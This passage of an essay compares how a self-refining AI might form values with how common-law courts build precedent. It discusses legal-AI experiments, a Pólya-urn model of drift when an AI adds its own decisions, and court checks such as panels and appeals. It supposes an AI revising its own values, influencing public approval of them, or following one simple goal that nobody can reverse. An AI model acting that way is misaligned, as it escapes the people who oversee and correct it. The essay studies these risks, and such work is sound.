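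This reply answers the demand for unanimous consent, but it doesn't show that consultation is enough. Therapists who never consented to the duty could still vote, and they persuaded a legislature to narrow it. The participants in these surveys can't vote out a company's board, and the company can rewrite the principles at any time. Consultation would come closer to a democratic decision if an outside body chose the participants and screened the statements, and if the company promised to adopt certain results or explain publicly why it had not. Until then, consultation is better evidence of whether the values are good than of whether they have legitimate authority over anyone.

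Any approval also goes out of date when an AI revises its own values. If the public approves a list of principles in June and the AI has changed how it applies half of them by December, the approval covers little of what it now does. People could instead vote on the procedure for making changes, including which ones the AI may make itself and which need another vote. Most citizens accept courts in roughly this way, without having read their rulings, and Tyler's findings suggest that they would put up with some results they disliked. But an AI that talks with millions of people can also influence whether they later approve its values. The vote would therefore have to include people who have never used it, and developers would have to keep it from campaigning.

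## What happens when AI systems are given precedents to follow?

People would want to know whether AI systems follow precedents before approving a procedure that relies on precedent. Researchers have begun to test this by giving language models past decisions and new cases to decide.

### Training data as precedent

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Nicholas Caputo argues that models already work much as judges do. A judge looks for a pattern in earlier decisions and extends it to the facts before her, much as a language model extends statistical patterns in its training data to the user's message. Caputo treats the training data as the model's precedent and its answer as "a kind of holding". For both, the past may support several answers. The judge chooses among them by considering justice, policy or principle. Caputo compares this with alignment, the effort to make models act on human values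 even when the most likely reply, such as a recipe for anthrax, would be harmful.

Caputo draws on two theories of judging. Ronald Dworkin held that judges should read past decisions in light of the principles that best justify them. Cass Sunstein describes judges who reason by analogy from case to case and can agree on a result without agreeing on a theory. Caputo matches Dworkin's theory with the written principles of Constitutional AI, and Sunstein's with methods that give a model decided cases. He wants developers to combine the two approaches, because decided cases can settle conflicts between principles and the public can debate a concrete case more easily than a principle.

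The comparison between training data and precedent is weaker. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who wrote that a system of precedent makes judges follow some decisions they disagree with. Training changes what a model is inclined to answer, so afterwards the model may no longer disagree. Training therefore resembles a judge's legal education more than a ruling that binds her.

Caputo's comparison also assumes that somebody else supplies the cases. Litigants bring cases to a judge, while developers choose a model's training data, mostly from text that people wrote for other reasons. A judge's ruling becomes a precedent for the next judge, but a model's answer becomes one only if somebody trains a later model on it. A self-refining AI could do that training itself, and would then be writing its own precedents.

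### Building a file of cases

Cases that a model can look up while it works are closer to what lawyers mean by precedent. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to assemble such cases and illustrates it with questions people might ask an AI about the law.

They first collected 33 questions, many of them from a legal-advice forum on Reddit. In one, the head of a mobile-game company asks what legal strategy to adopt. The company has millions of American users, sells their data and runs advertisements.

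In August 2023 they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts. The experts considered five kinds of reply to each question: a warning that the question breaks the rules, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, specific advice that cites laws, and a request for more information. The experts discussed which replies would suit a member of the public, and which details their answer depended on. For the game company, these details included where it operates, whether children play its games and whether its advertisers also collect data.

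GPT-4 then varied the questions one detail at a time. It produced three versions of the game company's question, in which the advertisers collect no data, collect it separately, or collect it and share it with the company. In the last step, crowd workers rate how appropriate and how harmful each reply would be, and correct any versions that make no sense. Each entry in the repository pairs a question with these ratings, so a model can use it as a precedent.

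Varying one detail at a time shows where people's judgment changes, which courts learn only when the right disputes reach them. California's Supreme Court took four years to get from *Tarasoff*, which involved an identifiable victim, to *Thompson*, which involved general threats. The repository is also separate from any one model, so a developer could give it to the next model and avoid losing all memory of old cases at once.

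But the crowd workers rate only how harmful a reply might be to themselves and to others who ask the same thing. If developers used the same form to build a repository for the emotional-support system, nobody would rate the harm to the woman a user threatens unless an expert had written her into the case. The ratings also come without reasons, so a later reader can infer which detail mattered only by comparing versions of a case.

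Feng and colleagues place their method in the tradition of casuistry, in which theologians and lawyers from the fourteenth to the seventeenth centuries reasoned about morals through the circumstances of particular cases. They note that modern scholars rejected it partly because people could use it manipulatively. Someone who chooses which cases to compare can find support for almost any conclusion. A public repository makes this harder, because others can point to the cases left out.

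### Deciding as a community has decided

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether past decisions guide a model better than written rules do. The model had to decide whether to keep or remove a comment in a Reddit community, and to rate how toxic a social media post was on a scale from 1 to 5. They counted as correct the moderators' actual decision in the first task and the average rating from a particular group of people in the second.

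Their method first uses software to find the 15 past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new one. GPT-4 Turbo then labels each past case, in a separate prompt, as a precedent or as not applicable, which is a simple form of distinguishing. Finally, a fixed procedure derives the decision from the cases labelled as precedents. For comparison, the same model decided the same cases using the community's published rules or the instructions given to the original raters. Chen and Zhang also had 95 people work through the cases with one kind of guidance or the other.

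The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with written rules.

| Group whose decisions they tried to match | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had often seen toxic posts but not been targets | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Raters who had often seen toxic posts and been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | +23.3 | +23.9 |
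| Reddit's Games community | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community, which judges personal conflicts | +3.3 | +10.6 |

The gains in the last row could be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents help less there because moderators in that community are lenient about ambiguous comments. The samples were also small, and the people who judged comments from the Coronavirus community saw only ten.

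Moderators' past decisions predict their other decisions better than their published rules do, which is unsurprising because communities leave many of their norms unwritten. The test measures agreement with the moderators, so a model would score higher for copying their prejudices. But a lower court also has to follow rulings it thinks unfair, so this is a reasonable test of whether a system can apply somebody else's case law.

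Chen and Zhang also asked the people in the precedent group to make their own decisions after reading the past cases, without holding them to the precedents they had chosen. In four of the five groups, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on written rules, while decisions that followed from the chosen precedents were. The exception was again AmItheAsshole, where free decisions beat the rules by 20 points. Reading past cases was therefore usually not enough to improve on written rules, which is discouraging for any AI design that only asks the system to consult its past decisions.

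They could not run this comparison with the model because a prompt containing all the precedents would have exceeded its length limit. Many current models could read such a prompt, and it would be worth knowing whether they are better than people at following precedents they are free to ignore. In the existing experiment, the software made the precedents binding, and the model could avoid applying one only by labelling it as not applicable.

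Accuracy also depended on how many past cases the software retrieved. With only one or three, it was erratic, and sometimes none of those cases pointed to the right answer. In the Games community, accuracy was still improving at ten cases. An AI will have few precedents for a new kind of problem, so its file will be least reliable on the problems where it most needs guidance.

### A language model as judge

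Chen and Zhang gave their model precedents but no particular reason to depart from them. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave a model such a reason by repeating an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges. The judges had decided an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experimenters varied whether the materials made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, while precedent had little effect. Precedent influenced OpenAI's GPT-4o, while sympathy had little effect, as had been the case with law students in the same experiment.

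Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the model Claude drafted and they edited, reports that they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary attributes this to the model's architecture, but the failed prompts can't rule out training as the cause, and different training might remove the habit.

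Posner and Saran think it is a strength that judges will depart from a rule that leads to a bad result. They conclude that GPT-4o is the worse judge because it decided as students did, and professionals are presumably better at the job. That inference is weak, because experience may have taught judges either when a rule is unjust or that nobody is likely to reverse them. The study also had only 31 judges across four versions of the case, or about eight per version.

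A judge who follows a bad precedent can still object to it. In a discussion of the experiment with the law professor Nancy Rapoport, the federal bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says that when the law compels a bad result, she will "hold [her] nose and do it". She may add a footnote explaining that a higher court's ruling binds her, and may urge that court to reconsider. This is close to Harlan's practice at the Supreme Court. The experiment measured which way GPT-4o ruled, so it can't show whether the model had any objection to a precedent it followed.

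In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used newer models to repeat an experiment previously run on 61 federal judges, which Spamann and Klerman (2023) had summarised in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*. The question was which state's law applied to a dispute over a car accident. As *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains, a court in Wyoming must use the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota must apply a looser standard and use the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the researchers took to be the state where both parties lived.

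Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, while the judges followed it 52 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it 92 per cent of the time, OpenAI's o4-mini 79, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50. Not all language models, therefore, adhere strictly to the law. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the sympathetic side, so the judges' sympathy in the war crimes case may have been specific to that case.

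Some of the judges' apparent errors may have been deliberate, since a loose standard lets them avoid a result that seems wrong. The experiment also tested whether the models could apply a legal test correctly, which is easier than following a precedent one has good reason to reject.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said the models are formalist because they learn about judging from published opinions, which give legal reasons and seldom mention sympathy, politics or doubt. He calls this account the "official story" of law. If he is right, Caputo's training data is a misleading record of how judges decide, and a model trained on it may follow precedent more faithfully than the judges who set it.

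Sympathy can sway models in other roles. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models played jurors with different backgrounds and heard emotional statements from defendants in controversial criminal cases. The simulated jurors held to their early impressions, and their decisions depended largely on ideology or affinity with the defendant. Because the researchers assigned each juror a profile, the models may have been acting out what they had learned about such people. Still, an emotional-support system regularly hears moving stories and isn't asked to act as an appeals judge, so it could be much less resistant to a persuasive user than GPT-4o's results suggest.

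Lawyers also disagree about whether models should interpret law at all. Some scholars and judges have asked chatbots what a disputed word in a contract or statute means. One federal judge asked them whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer did not decide the case. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

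### The same question in different words

To treat like cases alike, a system must recognise that two cases are alike even when people describe them differently. In 2023 Nino Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 language models more than a thousand moral scenarios and varied the form of the question. In scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, most models gave it, but some models' answers changed with the wording.

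Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in 2025 that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, and so gave opposite advice depending on whether the question was about acting or not acting. People did not show this bias. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Newer models may do better, as they did on the car accident, but a dilemma has no agreed answer for developers to train towards.

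Such inconsistency can affect users' own views. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes supported and sometimes opposed sacrificing one person to save five. People who read one of its answers shifted their views towards that answer, and underestimated how much it had influenced them.

A file of precedents could make a model more consistent, because its first answer would guide later ones. But if the first answer resulted from an accident of wording, the file would preserve it. Suppose the support system's first difficult case is phrased as "Should I break this user's confidence?", and the system says no mainly because it tends to say no. Later copies would find a recorded decision in favour of confidentiality and might supply good arguments for it. Wording also affects which precedents a system finds if it searches for similar text, as Chen and Zhang's software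 did. A user who describes his threat as a joke may bring up different cases from one who states it plainly.

### When the AI writes the precedents

In *Case Law Grounding*, people made all the decisions used as precedents, and the model's own decisions were never added. In the war crimes experiment, the precedent came from the case materials. These results show that models can apply case law that people supply, sometimes more faithfully than people do, but they are not evidence about a model that adds its own decisions to the precedents it follows.

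A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the support system's file holds two decisions from otherwise similar cases, one to alert somebody and one to keep a confidence. For each new case of that kind, the system copies a decision from the file at random. If its own decisions are not added to the file, it will alert somebody in about half of the cases, however long it runs.

Now suppose that each new decision joins the file. If the first new decision is an alert, two of the three decisions are alerts, so the next one is more likely to be an alert. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. In the long run, the share of alerts is equally likely to end up anywhere between none and all. In one run out of five, more than nine-tenths of the decisions will go the same way, although the system began with no preference. A system that always followed the majority of its file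 would settle on one answer even sooner.

If people first put 50 decisions of each kind into the file, the long-run share of alerts will be between 40 and 60 per cent in about 19 runs out of 20. A large stock of human decisions therefore limits this kind of drift. It does less against a steady bias, because a model that slightly favours confidentiality in every case will keep adding decisions with the same bias until they outnumber the human ones.

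A real model would also use its own judgment, which might correct early accidents or reinforce them. To find out which, researchers could plant a ruling in the file that the model would not have reached, labelled as its own. They could record whether the model follows the ruling, distinguishes it or asks somebody to overrule it, then repeat the test with the same ruling labelled as a human court's. They could then let the model add a thousand decisions of its own and have people judge a sample of them against decisions by copies that never saw the file. If the model followed planted rulings only when it already agreed with them, its file would constrain it about as little as precedent constrained the dissenting justices whom Segal and Spaeth studied.

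## Is it the case method or the institution that keeps court-made law moderate?

A model that adds its own decisions to its file can drift towards one answer by accident. Common-law courts have added to their own files for centuries without ending up with one simple goal. The prediction claim is that a reflecting AI would not end up with one either. That claim depends on whether court-made law stayed moderate and, if so, why.

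### Principles that spread

In *The Nature of the Judicial Process*, Benjamin Cardozo (1921), a judge on New York's highest court, described the "tendency of a principle to expand itself to the limit of its logic". People expect courts to treat like cases alike, so a judge who has accepted a principle once finds it hard to refuse it in the next case, and lawyers like a tidy system. Cardozo thought that a principle could be held back by its history, the customs of the community and, most importantly, the welfare of society, which included both good policy and ordinary standards of right conduct.

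The power of US police to search cars during an arrest grew and then shrank. In *Chimel v. California* (1969), the Supreme Court let police search the area within an arrested person's reach, because he might grab a weapon or destroy evidence. *New York v. Belton* (1981) extended this to the whole passenger compartment of a car. Many lower courts then allowed the search even when the driver was handcuffed in a police car and could reach nothing. Rodney Gant was in that position when Arizona officers found cocaine in his car. In *Arizona v. Gant* (2009), as Barrett recounts, the Court concluded that *Belton* had misapplied *Chimel*, and it cut the power back. The principle's history did restrain it, but only 28 years after *Belton*.

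Courts expanded the duty of manufacturers, and the expansion lasted. In the nineteenth century, someone injured by a defective product could normally sue only the person who had sold it to him. Courts made an exception for mislabelled poison, then for other dangerous things. In 1916, after a wheel collapsed on Donald MacPherson's Buick, Cardozo turned the exceptions into the rule and held that the maker owed a duty to the people likely to use the car, not just to the dealer who bought it. A federal appeals court had earlier ruled that Cadillac owed no such duty, and a trial judge had dismissed the case because of that ruling. The appeals court then followed New York and reversed him. From the 1960s, American courts held makers liable for defective products even when they had been careful. But Cardozo refused to extend liability to a water company whose hydrants allegedly had too little water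 to stop a fire. *Cardozo at 100* describes many such pairs of decisions by Cardozo.

Courts have also taken a principle to a terrible extreme. In 1829 John Mann shot and wounded Lydia, an enslaved woman he had hired, as she ran from a whipping. A North Carolina jury convicted him. Judge Thomas Ruffin reversed the conviction in *State v. Mann*, reasoning that a master's power "must be absolute, to render the submission of the slave perfect". He wrote that he felt the harshness of this principle as deeply as anyone. Ten years later he upheld a death sentence for a master who had tortured an enslaved woman to death, so he did recognize a limit on the master's power, though a very distant one.

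The premise of the prediction claim is therefore only partly true. Individual doctrines do go to extremes, and some stay there, but no single principle has absorbed all the others. Carmakers owe more than they once did, for example, but the aim of encouraging careful manufacturing has not spread to the law of wills. Court-made law has kept its many principles partly by staying untidy. Niblett and colleagues found that the economic loss rule never settled, and Farnsworth, in *The Economic Loss Rule*, calls its development the most confusing in a generation of American accident law. Having many principles also doesn't guarantee that they are good, since court-made law included the law of slavery.

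### What reasoning from cases can do

One explanation for this variety is the case method. Cardozo quotes the legal scholar Munroe Smith, who described the rules of case law as working hypotheses that courts continually retest. If a rule keeps producing unjust results, judges eventually reformulate it. A simple goal would often fail such tests, and each failure could add an exception to it.

In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a young man in New York had poisoned his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. He could argue that courts must carry out a valid will, and that civil courts may not add to the punishment for a crime. The court ruled against him on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Cardozo points out that logic could not choose between these principles, because each would have settled the case if followed to its limit. An agent with several principles likewise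 can't extend them all without limit.

But the case method didn't determine the choice in *Riggs* either. According to Cardozo, the judges were convinced that their choice led to justice. The principle they chose was also the most general of those competing. Cardozo traced reasoning by analogy to the mind's "constant striving" for a more inclusive unity, and that striving is close to the value systematization that Ngo fears in AI.

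The best defence of the case method is that distinguishing cases preserves exceptions, whereas a utilitarian would replace them all with one calculation. A commenter on Ngo's *Value systematization* argued that moral judgment may develop like skill at chess, where an expert's rules become finer and gain more exceptions. Another commenter answered that chess has one overriding value, winning. A player's exceptions all serve it, so having many particular rules doesn't prove that an agent has many ultimate values.

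Courts can also undo a rule by widening its exceptions. New York's courts once held, with a few exceptions, that only the parties to a contract could sue on it. They extended the exceptions for people the contract was meant to benefit, and by 1921 Cardozo thought little of the rule was left. England's courts refused these exceptions and kept the rule.

Ngo thinks an AI with ample memory has less need than a person to simplify its values. It could keep ten thousand exceptions where a judge would want a principle. But his essay also describes pressures towards simplicity. Gradient descent favours simple solutions, and developers often strengthen that tendency because it helps a model apply what it has learned to new tasks. An AI rewarded for describing its intentions accurately might also come to prefer intentions it can explain quickly. Exceptions in a separate file should be safer than exceptions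 in the weights because training doesn't compress the file, though training could still change how much the AI cares about its contents.

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, model how the law changes when each judge has a bias and can distinguish a precedent with some effort. In their model, the law improves on average because it becomes more precise and the judges' biases offset one another. They call this the Cardozo theorem, after Cardozo's remark that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another".

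A simple example separates the two benefits. Suppose threats are graded from 1 to 10, and the best rule for the support system is to alert someone at 4 or above if the user names a victim and at 6 or above otherwise. A judge who worries too much about violence decides a case with a named victim and sets the line at 3 for every threat. Later, somebody distinguishes the cases without a named victim.

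| Who distinguishes the later case | Line if a victim is named (best: 4) | Line if no victim is named (best: 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| The same judge | 3 | 5 |
| A judge who worries too much about confidentiality | 3 | 7 |

Distinguishing makes the law more precise in both of the last two rows. With two judges, the system alerts too often in one kind of case and too seldom in the other, so the errors roughly offset, but with one judge it alerts too often in both. An AI reasoning alone from its own cases can therefore make its rules more precise without removing its bias.

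### The limits that an institution sets

Barrett argues that stare decisis matters less to the stability of constitutional law than people suppose, and that other features of the system may matter more. Federal courts can't give advisory opinions, lower courts must follow the Supreme Court, and the justices consider only the question the parties present. A judge could reason from cases without any of these constraints.

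The history of "liberty of contract" supports her. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with the freedom to make contracts. Justice Holmes dissented, and in 1921 Cardozo thought Holmes's view had already won. But two years later the Court relied on the same freedom to strike down a minimum wage for women. It gave up the doctrine only in 1937, after Roosevelt's landslide re-election, when one justice changed sides. New appointments made the change secure.

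Better information also helped. New York's highest court struck down a ban on night work for women in 1907 and upheld a similar ban in 1915. Cardozo attributed the change to fuller knowledge of social workers' findings, which the judges could not have worked out from their own precedents.

Having several judges may also restrain a principle by making it hard for a court to follow any one line of reasoning. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a vote on one question, but most cases contain several. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) imagine three judges deciding a contract case in which the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

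| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he breach it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on each question and combine the answers, the defendant is liable. If they vote on the result, he wins two to one. Each judge is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox, and they argued in an earlier article that neither way of voting is always better. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved more generally in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, counts all members equally and treats all questions alike.

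The Supreme Court faced something similar in 1949. The Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states, and the justices had to decide whether Congress could also let them hear disputes between those citizens and residents of Washington, D.C. Two justices said yes because the District counts as a state. Three said that it doesn't, but that Congress could open the courts to its residents under another power. The other four rejected both arguments. The statute was upheld by five votes to four, although seven justices rejected the first argument and six rejected the second.

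Kornhauser and Sager conclude that an idealised individual could make all her reasons and decisions fit together, but that groups can't achieve this perfect integrity. Disagreement on panels may therefore be one reason no single theory has come to govern the law. Even if every judge had a complete theory, the court might not apply any of them consistently. A single AI would have no such difficulty in following one theory to all its conclusions.

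But inconsistency is a crude safeguard, because it obstructs good principles as readily as bad ones. It also arises only when members disagree, so a panel of copies with the same leanings will rarely produce it.

### Hercules

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a judge, Hercules, with superhuman learning and unlimited time. Hercules looks for the principles that fit past decisions well enough and justify them best. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Hercules considers the case of a woman who suffered shock when she saw her injured family in hospital after a road accident. He tests several principles against earlier cases. One would compensate only physical injury, another only people who were at the scene, and a third would compensate whenever doing so made the community richer in the long run. He rejects principles that don't fit the cases or that draw arbitrary lines.

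Kornhauser and Sager complain that Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, is "condemned to labor on alone". Dworkin never asked, for example, whether a judge should compromise her own best view to bring her colleagues closer to it. This is a serious gap in an account of courts, but because Hercules works alone, he is a better model of a solitary AI than any actual judge.

Greater capacity could therefore let an AI keep complicated values, as Ngo expects, but it could also let the AI build the complete theory that busy judges seldom attempt. Dworkin didn't expect that theory to be simple. Hercules has to fit it to past decisions, much as Ngo's conservative agent has to preserve its old values, and this leaves him with a body of principles about people's rights. However, he may dismiss some past decisions as mistakes, and he judges for himself how many, so no colleague would stop him from dismissing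 more if he came to care more about simplicity.

### A real judge with a simple theory

Richard Posner, the father of the Eric Posner who tested GPT-4o as a judge, came unusually close to bringing a single goal to the bench. As a law professor in the 1970s, he argued that common-law judges had largely promoted the wealth of society, and that they should. He measured wealth by what people are willing to pay for things. His favourite illustration was a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which makes a person negligent if he omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss. If a fence costs 800 and would remove a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 100,000, the expected loss is

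0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000,

so the owner should build the fence.

That rule is sensible for fences, but in *The Economics of Justice* (1981), Posner defended wealth maximization as a moral standard. He accepted that people too poor to support themselves would have no say in how society uses its resources unless someone with money cared about them. By the same reasoning, the support system would protect a rich woman more carefully than a poor one. Dworkin had already objected to the standard with the example of a book that Derek would sell for $2 and Amartya would buy for $3. If a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, society's wealth rises by a dollar, but Dworkin saw no improvement. Wealth is also easy to count, as are the targets in Ainslie's account of misers.

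Posner served on the federal appeals court in Chicago from 1981 to 2017, and his colleagues and superiors limited what he could do with the theory. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), he turned the test for granting an order before trial into a formula, which told judges to grant the order if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it. If P is 0.6, Hp is 100 and Hd is 200, the expected harm is 60 (0.6 × 100) from refusing the order and 80 (0.4 × 200) from granting it, so the court should refuse. One judge on the panel dissented and criticised the formula, and another panel soon explained that the formula only summarised the traditional test.

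Precedent constrained Posner in *Khan v. State Oil* (1996). Since 1968 the Supreme Court had forbidden suppliers to cap the prices that retailers charged, a rule that many economists thought harmed customers. Posner agreed with the economists and wrote that the precedent was unsound, but he applied it because only the Supreme Court could overrule it, which it did the next year.

Precedent did not always constrain Judge Richard Posner. When he retired, he told the *New York Times* that he first asked what a sensible resolution of the dispute would be, and only then whether a recent Supreme Court precedent or some other legal obstacle stood in the way. He thought such precedents were often easy to get around.

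Posner retreated from the theory itself in his books. In *The Problems of Jurisprudence* (1990), he called the strongest argument for wealth maximization practical, not moral, and he came to describe himself as a pragmatist. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2005) also weakened his historical claim. In their model, the common law reaches efficient rules "only under very special circumstances", although it improves on average under more plausible ones.

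Posner retreated from his theory in a book because of his critics' arguments, and perhaps his own reaction to what the theory implied, but no court forced him to. As a judge, he would have been limited by his colleagues and the Supreme Court even if he had never changed his mind. If an AI adopted one simple goal and nobody could outvote or reverse it, only its own reaction to the consequences could stop it.

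### Judges as human beings

That reaction may be the real source of moderation in courts. Cardozo wrote that the "great tides and currents" that carry other people along do not pass judges by. He imagined a judge who thinks it a sin to go to the theatre, and argued that where the law is unsettled, the judge should follow the community's standards over his own. Most judges would do so anyway, because they already share most of those standards. They also live under much of the law they make. A justice who lets police search cars probably owns a car, and rulings about therapy affect judges too, since they and their families see therapists.

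This explanation also accounts for some of the worst case law. Ruffin owned slaves and would never be in Lydia's position. The judges who invented the fellow-servant rule did not work on the railways. The jurors who convicted Mann did not have to work out what the principle of slavery required, and they did not go nearly as far as Ruffin's reasoning took him. But if Ruffin was sincere about his feelings, ordinary sympathy was not enough to stop a judge who believed his principle required the result.

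An AI trained on human writing may have absorbed much of ordinary moral feeling, and its developers try to add more, but it doesn't live under its own rules. If the support system sets its threshold for alerting the police too low, it can't learn this from its own experience, because nobody will report it to the police for once saying something alarming in a bad mood.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

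In France, no single decision formally binds later judges, though they usually follow settled lines of decisions. French law is not noticeably more extreme than English law, so moderation does not seem to require binding precedent. But French judges also learn from one case after another. Cardozo quotes the president of France's highest court as saying that judges had adapted Napoleon's code by asking what its drafters would have wanted in modern conditions.

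The English Court of Chancery shows how court-made law can develop without panels of judges. For centuries the Lord Chancellor decided its most important cases alone, and in the seventeenth century John Selden joked that its justice varied with the length of the Chancellor's foot. By the early nineteenth century, chancellors had turned its law into a dense and fairly stable body of rules by following their predecessors' decisions. These rules did not reduce to one simple goal, even though a single judge decided at a time. But the Chancellor was still subject to outside checks, since the House of Lords could reverse him and governments replaced him.

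These comparisons make it less likely that court-made law needs binding precedent or panels of judges to stay moderate. Cardozo's account makes it less likely that the case method is enough on its own, since he thought principles expand until something else stops them. But every judge in these examples was human, so history can't show how much moderation depends on having human judges.

Experiments with AI could help separate the effects of the case method from those of the institution. Researchers might give models the same thousand hard cases about confidentiality, in random order. Some models would decide from past decisions and others from written principles. Within each group, some would decide alone, and others would sit on panels of different models, with a further panel to hear appeals. After every hundred cases, the researchers would check how well a single factor, such as the expected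 number of lives saved, predicted the decisions. If its predictions improved over time for solitary models but not for panels, the institution would be the likely cause of moderation. If they improved only for models that worked from principles, the likely cause would be the case method. If they improved for no group, the likeliest cause would be moral habits that the models had learned in training. The researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with models whose training had weakened those habits.

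The test should also include someone who argues for the simple goal in every case. Posner's theory spread by argument, and a test without such arguments wouldn't show whether the model can resist them. If moderation turned out to depend on learned moral habits, developers would have to repeat the test for each new model, because a change in training could unintentionally remove those habits.
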